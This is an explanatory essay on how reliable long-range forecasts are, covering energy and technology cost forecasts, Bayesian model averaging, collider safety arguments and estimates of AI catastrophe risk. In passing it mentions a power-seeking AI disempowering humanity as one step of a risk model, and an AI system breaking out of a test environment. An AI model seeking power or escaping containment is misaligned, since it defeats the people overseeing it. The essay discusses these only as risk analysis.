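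A forecast can also be accurate for the wrong reasons. The 1963 projection was almost exactly right for 1980 because energy use grew faster than expected before the embargo and more slowly afterwards. A check in 1980 would have made the method look reliable, though its projection was later off by 37%. Hans Landsberg, the projection's lead author, wrote two decades later that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

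The physicist Amory Lovins came closest to the country's total energy use in 2000, with a 1976 scenario meant to show that a low-energy future was feasible. But his scenario had energy use falling by the end of the century, when it was rising. It also had renewable sources supplying about a quarter of the country's energy, when the actual share was 7%, and nuclear power supplying none. The accuracy of his total is therefore poor evidence that he had the causes right.

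Some forecasts extended trends that could not have lasted. In the 1960s, Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of American energy going into electricity generation was growing by 2.6% a year, and he projected that it would reach about 50% by 2000. The actual share that year was 33%. If his trend had continued, the share would have passed 100% in about 2027.

Other forecasters wanted to promote the technology they were forecasting. In 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission published optimistic projections of electricity demand and nuclear costs, which Craig and colleagues describe as an attempt to sell nuclear plants. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

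### How errors grow while a trend lasts

The energy forecasts failed when a long-standing relationship stopped holding. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured errors in more ordinary cases by testing one simple forecasting method on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and beer.

They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount, μ, plus a random shock. The forecaster doesn't know μ, so she estimates it by averaging the last *m* yearly changes, and she extends that average τ years into the future. Her error then has two parts:

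error = τ × (μ − estimated μ) + (sum of τ yearly shocks)

Let *K*² be the variance of one year's shock. Independent shocks add up, so after τ years their total has a variance of τ*K*². The average of *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the mistake by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The expected squared error is therefore:

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

(Farmer and Lafond add a correction because the forecaster has to estimate *K* as well.)

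The first term, τ, is chance variation, which would remain even if she knew the average rate perfectly. The second, τ²/*m*, is parameter uncertainty. It grows faster than the first as the forecast extends further ahead, but shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when she forecasts as many years ahead as she has yearly changes to learn from. With five changes and a 20-year forecast, the terms are 20 and 80, so 80% of the expected squared error comes from misjudging the rate. With 33 changes, the second term falls to about 12.

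Neither term allows for a change in the trend, because μ has the same value in every past and future year. In the earlier storage device example, the formula would describe the errors under the steady pace and leave out the slowdown.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. For each technology, they picked a past year, used only the six years of costs up to that point (five yearly changes), and forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data. They repeated this from every possible starting year. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead to compare with the actual costs.

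The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to runs of fast or slow progress. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. A version of the model that includes such runs fits the errors well, but they chose the strength of the runs to match those errors. This gave a value of 0.63, where zero means no runs, while estimating it directly from the cost records gave about 0.25.

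Some of that gap may be model error. Several trends in the data changed, and Farmer and Lafond did not model these changes, which added to the errors they measured. They say their records are too short to tell whether their model has the right form.

Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that some technologies can be forecast 20 years ahead, though only with wide margins. They argue that breaks in trend were neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. They used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, to 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Their formula gives a middle estimate of about 15 cents for 2030, with a two-in-three chance of a price between 5 and 42 cents. They gave a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

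Comparing two such formulas is a weak test for model error. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles, did best. Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law overestimates a cost, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. If production grows at a steady rate, the two laws give almost the same forecast, so their agreement gives little protection against a change that would make both wrong.

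Such changes can also speed up progress. Rocket launches have become cheaper as total payload has grown, and according to *From Sputnik to Starship*, a statistical test suggests that costs have fallen faster relative to payload growth since about 2010. A forecast based on the earlier decades would have overestimated today's launch costs.

### Experts and formulas

Formulas seem to predict the cost of a given technology better than experts do. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took expert estimates from earlier studies, made forecasts with Wright's and Moore's laws using only data from before each forecast date, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. The formulas' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs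 more often.

Although the formulas did better than the experts, both underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change in the energy sector, driven by government policies and market forces. If they are right, the underestimates were mainly model error. One of the researchers, Laura Diaz Anadon, cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they studied a single period and a group of related technologies, so other fields may differ.

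Battery prices are an extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which together suggested that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024.

Experts also tend to be overconfident. Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges for costs in 2030 were generally narrower than the formulas' ranges. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with too many outcomes outside the experts' ranges. A study described in Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) found that economic forecasters set their ranges too wide for periods under a year, but much too narrow for periods of one to two years.

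Experts may do better if researchers ask them to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation those parts need, the method described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to convert these ratings into a rate of cost reduction. For wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs 83% to 100% of the time. The method assumes that new technologies will behave like older ones of the same type.

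### Forecasts made by judgement

Some long-range questions have no record of past costs to extrapolate from, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer horizons for borders than for nuclear weapons. How far ahead judgement is useful therefore seems to depend on the subject. Both subjects change slowly, and the safest guess was usually no change, so they are an easier test than forecasting a technology that nobody has built.

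Forecasts about AI have had less time to be tested. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity, and in 2025 it checked the questions that had come due. Both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025.

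Forecasts made closer to the event were better. Epoch AI scored the forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025 about the state of AI at the end of that year. The survey's organisers had recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly AI newsletter, and half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
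|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
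| Americans naming computers or technological change as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The revenue error was mostly a parameter error. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an outdated number for OpenAI, and many people multiplied it by two or three. The true starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was too low because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

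The survey provided much less evidence about which long-range model is right. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute's check also found little relationship between people's accuracy and how likely they had thought human extinction to be. Rival models of AI progress give similar forecasts for the next year, so a one-year test mainly measures whether people know the current rate of progress.

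Long-range technology forecasts have not all erred in the same direction. Forecasters expected too much energy use and too little progress in solar power and batteries, but they also expected nuclear power to be far cheaper than it was. They mostly underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress beyond about 11 years ahead was slightly slower than the formula predicted, though few technologies had records that long. Past errors about batteries or nuclear power therefore don't justify moving every AI date earlier or later.

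### Gaps in the record

Very few people have scored forecasts that look decades ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, searched for studies that scored large collections of them and found only a few, all with serious limitations. The follow-up study it commissioned was also hard to learn from. A common problem is that the original forecasts were too vague to score. *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* criticises forecasters for rarely looking back at their own past work.

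The existing studies also contain less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The dozens of American energy forecasts were all for one country and one year, and nearly all failed to predict the same fall in energy growth, so they are closer to one large failure than to dozens of separate ones. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily, since forecasts made in 1970 and 1971 about the same product cover mostly the same years. Their forecasts extend only 20 years ahead, partly because so few records go further.

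The 53 technologies are also a selected group. Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost records they could find, which exist mainly for products that reached the market and stayed there. They began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the full record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that it would. The formula therefore describes errors for technologies that kept improving. Errors are probably larger for a new technology, which may not keep improving.

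Forecasting a falling cost also differs from forecasting the arrival of something new. Solar panels existed in every year of their record, so forecasters only had to predict their price. Forecasters of advanced AI have to predict when a system will first cross a threshold, and they disagree about where the threshold is. Sarma and colleagues point out that their field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. The one-year survey and the 2022 tournament cover test scores and revenue, which are at most steps towards advanced AI.

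Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Craig and colleagues note that a warning may lead people to avoid the problem it predicts, and that some of the energy studies of the 1970s did influence policy. In that decade, California officials argued that demand for air conditioning would soon level off because nearly every home in the hot Sacramento valley already had it. Their analysis influenced state and later federal law, electricity demand fell, and power companies cancelled many of their planned plants. People acting on the old forecasts may therefore account for part of the gap between those forecasts and the actual figure of 103 exajoules in 2000.

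## Can the chance that a model is wrong be given a number?

The standard way to do this is Bayesian model averaging. The forecaster lists the models she thinks possible, gives each a probability, and uses those probabilities as weights to average the models' forecasts. With *X* for the event, *D* for the data so far and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on for the models:

P(*X* | *D*) = Σ P(*X* | *Mᵢ*, *D*) × P(*Mᵢ* | *D*)

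Each model's weight comes from Bayes' rule. It is proportional to the model's prior probability, which the forecaster chose before looking at the data, multiplied by the probability of the data under that model:

P(*Mᵢ* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *Mᵢ*) × P(*Mᵢ*)

Suppose the forecaster from the storage device example wants to know the chance that the milestone arrives within 15 years. It is about 95% under model A, which assumes a steady pace, and 0.6% under model B, which assumes a slowdown. Both models fit the past record equally well, so the record doesn't change the weights she first gave them. Her combined estimate is 48% if she began with equal weights, 86% if she began with 90% on model A, and 10% if she began with 10% on model A.

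New data would help, but slowly. If the second doubling arrives after four years, as model A predicts, that is only about twice as likely under A as under B, because B's margin of error is wide. Someone who initially gave model A a 10% chance of being right would raise it to 19%. If the third doubling arrives after six years, also as A predicts, that date is about ten times as likely under A as under B, and the same person would think A slightly more probable than B. By then, more than half of model A's ten years would have passed.

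The method works better when the data contain some evidence about which model is right. Kaptein proves that, under certain conditions, averaging over rival causal structures leads to the best decisions. His simulations also show that statistical tests can sometimes supply the weights, though only with strong assumptions about how the data arose. In his job training example, suppose that training raises employment by 10 percentage points if it works, and by nothing if trainees do better only because keener people sign up. With weights of 60% and 40%, the average effect is 6 points. An agency that needs 8 points to justify the cost would expand the programme if it treated the more likely explanation as certain, but not if it averaged.

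### Missing models and near-copies

Bayes' rule only compares the listed models with one another. Suppose the data had a one-in-a-million chance under model A and a one-in-a-billion chance under model B, and the forecaster began with equal weights. Model A ends up with 99.9% of the weight, although both models predicted the data very badly. More data usually make this worse if the true model is missing, because the weight concentrates on the least bad of the listed models.

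The forecaster can try to fix this by reserving some weight, say 10%, for "none of these". Her 48% chance of the milestone arriving within 15 years then becomes a range from 43% to 53%, because the chance could be anything from 0 to 100% under a model that nobody has thought of. She also can't use Bayes' rule to update the 10%, since she can't say how probable the data were under an unknown model. She has to adjust it by judgement, much as Eli Lifland did when he moved his AI forecast later to allow for mistakes in his own model.

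Near-copies of a model distort the forecast in a different way. Suppose she adds two variants of model A, with doubling times of 1.9 and 2.1 years, and gives all four models equal weight. Her forecast rises from 48% to 71%, though she has learned nothing about the device. She can prevent this by splitting model A's original 50% weight among its three versions, but then she has to decide which models count as versions of the same idea.

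A count of published models can overstate how many distinct models there are. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on the chance of an AI catastrophe, the health economist Alex Bates searched two online forums for models that set out the steps to catastrophe and gave each step a probability. He found eleven. One was by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and the other ten were reviews of Carlsmith's work that changed his numbers but kept essentially the same steps. The eleven amount to one model with eleven useful opinions about its parameters.

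### When the argument itself may be flawed

Suppose a safety report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers shouldn't simply adopt that number, because it is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. With *X* for the disaster and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is:

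P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

This is model averaging with two entries, the argument and everything else. In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The first term is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

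Ord and colleagues have some evidence for the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so they treat that range as a lower bound, though they accept that physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers.

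They also think that the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty is too crude for this purpose, because it leaves out slips in the calculations and failures of the background theory. So they split the chance that an argument is sound into three factors:

P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

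The formula makes a large difference only when the stated probability is extreme. Doubt about the argument hardly changes a stated risk of 10%, but it can make a risk of one in a billion many times larger. It can also lower a very high estimate. Suppose the estimated risk of a disaster is 99%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall risk is then about 81%.

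### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Some worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, more than a million times the stated risk.

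The safety case did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived countless natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so the Earth's survival is much weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which suggests that the original conclusion was right.

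The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar fear about black holes. Its physicists published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, told a conference that the chance was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The same work objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far larger than the estimate itself.

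Ord and colleagues instead asked how small the risk would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster has to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative. The collider's years of safe operation since then can't settle the matter, because both sides thought a disaster very unlikely.

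### The number nobody knows

The weak point in the formula is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The table repeats the one-in-a-billion example with different values of this probability.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
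| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The total depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues call the hardest number to estimate. A flaw in the argument doesn't show that the experiment is dangerous. Someone who finds one goes back roughly to what she would have believed without the argument, and those beliefs vary widely from person to person.

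Someone who knows little about an event can still reasonably be very confident that it won't happen. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, calls choosing a middling number out of modesty "humility bias" and gives the example of a man who knows nothing about volcanoes. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't erupt catastrophically in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

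How the question is asked can matter even more. titotal describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in __", after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, and the median was 1 in 15 million. The two answers differ by a factor of 750,000, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. The same effect could distort anyone's intuitive estimate of P(*X* | not *A*).

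The Reflective Altruism blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to giving implausible claims a substantial probability without substantial new evidence. This objection has some force against the collider calculation, which shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who argues for a probability below 0.15%. But someone who argues for one in a billion also needs a reason, and can't take it from the safety report, because the question is what to believe if the report is wrong.

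Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their formula could be used to forbid anything, even dropping a pencil, since no argument that this is safe is infallible. They replied that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. Colliders are different because physicists had described specific ways things might go wrong. The formula is therefore most useful when there is a plausible mechanism for harm and the only reassurance is a long or untested argument.

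A second argument for safety helps if it would still hold when the first failed. Two independent arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, would both fail once in a million cases. But if a tenth of the flaws in the first argument would also break the second, both would fail once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. The physicists assessing the black hole risk offered three arguments in sequence. They argued first that black holes would evaporate. Their second argument was that any stable ones would keep an electric charge, so the effects of natural collisions would have been visible. Their third was that if stable, neutral ones could grow quickly, they would already have destroyed dense stars. Having three arguments makes the case much stronger, though all three rely on some of the same physics.

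### A 1.6% risk of AI catastrophe

Estimates of AI risk are rarely tiny, so they raise the different problem of what to do with a wide spread of middling probabilities. Bates wrote his essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% once someone builds AI with general abilities. His best estimate of the risk of an out-of-control AI was 1.6%.

Bates used Carlsmith's chain of six steps, all of which must happen for the catastrophe to occur. For instance, safe systems must be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and an AI that seeks power must gain enough to disempower humanity permanently. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the ones before it. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%.

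He then had a computer pick one person's answer for each step at random, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Low answers have a large effect because high answers elsewhere can't make up for them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that. Bates concluded from this lopsided spread that "means are misleading" and that we probably live in a low-risk world.

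His 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%, six times as high.

Critics objected that 9.65% is the better summary, and the mathematics mostly supports them. When the draws for each step are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the survey answers gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation, so the random draws did not lower the mean risk. The 18.7% that Bates started from was higher because he had averaged the odds geometrically within each step. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from where he took the geometric means, not from finding a lower average risk.

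### When a decision needs the mean

Suppose a fifth of the houses on an estate have bad wiring, which gives them a 50% chance of a fire over some period, while the others have a 1% chance. The ordinary mean of these chances across all the houses is 10.8%, and the geometric mean of the odds is about 2.5%. Out of 1,000 houses, 108 will burn on average. An insurer that can't tell the houses apart and uses the geometric mean will set premiums for 25 fires and collect less than a quarter of what it has to pay out.

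With a loss *L*, and with *wᵢ* for the chance of being in a situation where the risk is *pᵢ*, the calculation is:

expected loss = *L* × Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

The sum is the ordinary mean, which is the number to use when someone has to act before finding out which situation they are in and the harm is the same size in each. A government deciding today how much to spend on AI safety is in roughly that position.

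The spread still matters if she can find out more, or if different situations call for different measures. The owner of one of the houses would do better to have the wiring checked than to insure it at the average rate. Bates similarly recommends more research into whether the risk from AI is high or low, and a separate strategy for each case. He also accepts that people can dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and says the distribution matters more to him than any summary of it.

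Geometric means are suited to pooling the opinions of people who have each weighed all the evidence they know. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds scored somewhat better than the ordinary mean. It also gives more weight to a well-informed person with an extreme view. If one expert says 10% and another changes her answer from 0.1% to 0.01%, the ordinary mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean falls from 1% to 0.3%.

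*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. The ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If she thinks one expert is right and the other wrong, the ordinary mean follows from the rules of probability. The same goes for rival models, since at most one of them can be true.

Bates's 5,000 results fit neither case neatly. Each combines the answers of up to six people, so a single result may represent a view that nobody holds. The geometric mean also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the answers, the mean rose to about 7%.

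### One chain of steps

All these figures depend on Carlsmith's chain being the right model. Bates acknowledges that his results hold only under specific structural assumptions and that he found just one structure to test. He also notes that this structure allows for only one advanced AI, though containing one doesn't guarantee that people will contain the next. He tried a shorter version with four steps, which gave similar results, but that version is nearly a copy of the original.

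Forecasts that multiply a long chain of probabilities are easy to get wrong. In 2015, as titotal recounts, the forecaster Nate Silver assumed that Donald Trump had to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination, with a 50% chance at each, and so gave him a 2% chance overall. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. One upset can't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but the stages were probably not independent, since getting through the early ones is evidence that a candidate is strong enough to get through the later ones.

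A catastrophe might also have several possible causes, any one of which would be enough. Six independent causes with a 10% chance each give a total risk of 47%. In a model like this, the total is at least as high as the risk from the most likely cause, however low the others are.

Suppose someone gives Bates's chain a weight of 70% and this second model 30%. These weights, like the six routes, are invented. The combined risk is 21% if the risk under the chain is 9.65%, and 15% if it is 1.6%. The dispute over means changes the chain's risk sixfold but the combined risk by less than a third, because most of the combined risk comes from the second model, despite its lower weight. Bates called the effect of different structures the most important gap in understanding his essay had revealed.

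### Ranges instead of single numbers

If nobody can justify one set of weights, a forecaster can calculate the answer for every set she finds defensible and report the lowest and highest results. For the storage device, she might accept any weight on model A between 30% and 70%, which gives a chance of between 29% and 67% that the milestone arrives within 15 years. If she also reserves 10% for models that nobody has thought of, the range widens to 26% to 70%.

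Even when there are plenty of data, a single number can fail to show how much it depends on the choice of model. titotal extrapolated a statistical pattern in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that would kill everyone. This gave a chance of three in a billion over 50 years, which titotal advised readers not to take very seriously. The pattern held over about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation extended it by another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

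People who publish single numbers often mean them as rough estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the three who proposed the flawed-argument formula, has also published a table of risks to humanity. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he tells readers that the figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude. Giving ranges would make this imprecision harder to overlook.

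titotal goes further and thinks that estimates of extinction risk are so uncertain that they confuse more than they inform. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to this kind of doubt that people who can't avoid a choice have only rough and contested probabilities to work with, because doing nothing is one of the options. A range is a reasonable compromise, though its ends are also matters of judgement, and someone can make it look impressively cautious by widening it until it no longer rules anything out.

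How much precision a forecaster needs depends on the decision. If preparing for the storage device is worthwhile for a company at any chance above 20%, it is worthwhile across the whole range from 26% to 70%, and arguing over the weights would be a waste of time. If it is worthwhile only above 50%, the range doesn't settle the matter, and the company needs either better evidence about the models or a rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities.

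## Is an unreliable forecast a good reason not to act?

An unreliable forecast is a weak basis for restricting a technology, but it does not follow that the government should leave the technology alone, because predicting the consequences of doing so also takes a forecast. People have argued about this most fiercely over the claim that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In that dispute, "not acting" usually means not restricting AI.

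### Nobody foresaw what printing would do

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can predict the longer-term effects of a radically new technology. Nobody at the start of the printing era or the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes to come. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen would still choose to have printing. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including human extinction.

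Cowen also suggests why thoughtful people become convinced of the danger. He argues that destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which everything ends is easier to tell than one in which people adapt and society holds together. He thinks that the longer someone reasons about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic she becomes, and that the detail of her argument gives her an "illusion of predictability".

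Finally, Cowen denies that anyone can choose to keep things as they are. Americans have lived through unusually stable decades, which he thinks are ending with or without AI, so the question for him is whether they get something in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI could bring immense benefits and help with other dangers. If America waits, China may take the lead, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. He wants to "take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and has funded some of it. Two months later, in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he added that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom over a risk that is far from certain.

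The history of printing supports Cowen's agnosticism better than it supports his case for going ahead with AI. Someone in 1450 who couldn't foresee the effects of printing had no more reason to expect modern science than religious war. People today know that printing turned out well on balance, but using that to predict the outcome of AI assumes the two are similar. Cowen's claims about China and international agreements are also forecasts, though he could answer that they concern the near future, which he thinks people can predict a little.

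His claim may also be too broad. *Thinking about Life with AI*, a discussion of his essay on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, recalls a 1950 magazine article about life in 2000. Its author anticipated video calls and easy-to-clean fabrics but still had "the housewife of 2000" doing the shopping and cleaning. Some technical changes may be easier to foresee than the social changes that follow. Whether a future AI system will reliably obey its operators is partly a technical question, so it may be easier to predict than AI's effect on civilisation.

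### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He described the fallacy as concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he too thought that people would probably survive, but he argued that uncertainty can't be what makes survival likely. He couldn't tell what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he considered three possibilities.

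On the first reading, the argument is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence people should stick to that low base rate. Alexander asks the reader to imagine a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, and there are no earlier starships from which to calculate a base rate. For AI, one could cite a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everybody, or about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which would suggest a rate near 100%. Cowen doesn't offer the argument needed to choose between these comparisons.

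Even the hundred harmless inventions don't imply that the rate of disaster is zero. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next trial will be a disaster, after *n* harmless ones, as 1/(*n* + 2). With a hundred inventions, that is about 1%. The rule starts by treating every possible rate of disaster as equally likely. Many people would find that too pessimistic, and a more optimistic starting assumption gives a lower answer, but then much of the reassurance comes from the assumption. The count is also biased, because nobody would be alive to count an invention that had killed everyone. The Earth's survival was weak evidence about particle colliders for the same reason.

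On the second reading, extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is about 1%. But anyone can lower that figure by inventing more outcomes. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us or convert us to their religion. These possibilities differ in how specific they are and how likely they are.

The third reading is that a claim nobody can prove should get a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with the start of the coronavirus pandemic. By his account, doctors took a lack of studies on human-to-human transmission as a reason to relax, even though they also had no evidence that the virus couldn't spread between people.

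Alexander's own rule for total ignorance also has a weakness, because the probability it gives depends on how you divide up the possibilities. He says that a statement you know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should get a probability of 50%. Extinction from AI gets 50% if the only options are that AI kills everyone or doesn't, but a third if the options are extinction, survival under human control and survival under machine control, all treated as equally likely. This is the same problem he found in the argument from a hundred outcomes. It doesn't affect his 33%, which he says came from thinking about the question at length.

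### Why disaster stories come easily

Alexander quotes Cowen's remark that destruction is easier to describe than adaptation, but he doesn't answer it or include it in any of his three readings. The remark has some force as a claim about how much an argument for disaster should change someone's mind.

Suppose a clever person would come up with a convincing disaster story 90% of the time if a technology were dangerous, and 80% of the time if it were safe. By Bayes' rule, hearing such a story should multiply the odds of danger by only 90/80. Someone who started with a 10% probability of danger should raise it to about 11%. If she raised it to 40% because of the story, she has made the mistake Cowen warns about.

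The energy forecasts of the 1970s give his point some support, since some of the models behind them left out how technology responds to economic conditions. Someone imagining a catastrophe can similarly easily leave out how people would respond, since she'd have to imagine thousands of small adjustments.

But if she discounts the stories, she only returns to the 10% she started with. Cowen's point gives her no reason to start at 1% or one in a million. It also applies to stories about the dangers of caution, such as the one in which America hesitates and China wins, which is short, vivid and easy to tell.

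Some arguments about danger depend less on storytelling. An engineer can show that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. Evidence that an AI system breaks out of a test environment is similar. It can't establish that AI will kill everyone, but we are much more likely to see it if AI is hard to control than if it is easy, so it is better evidence than another plausible scenario.

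### Guesses that differ a hundredfold

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a narrower argument in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments basing policy on forecasts of human extinction, but not to people making such forecasts, which they think companies may find useful.

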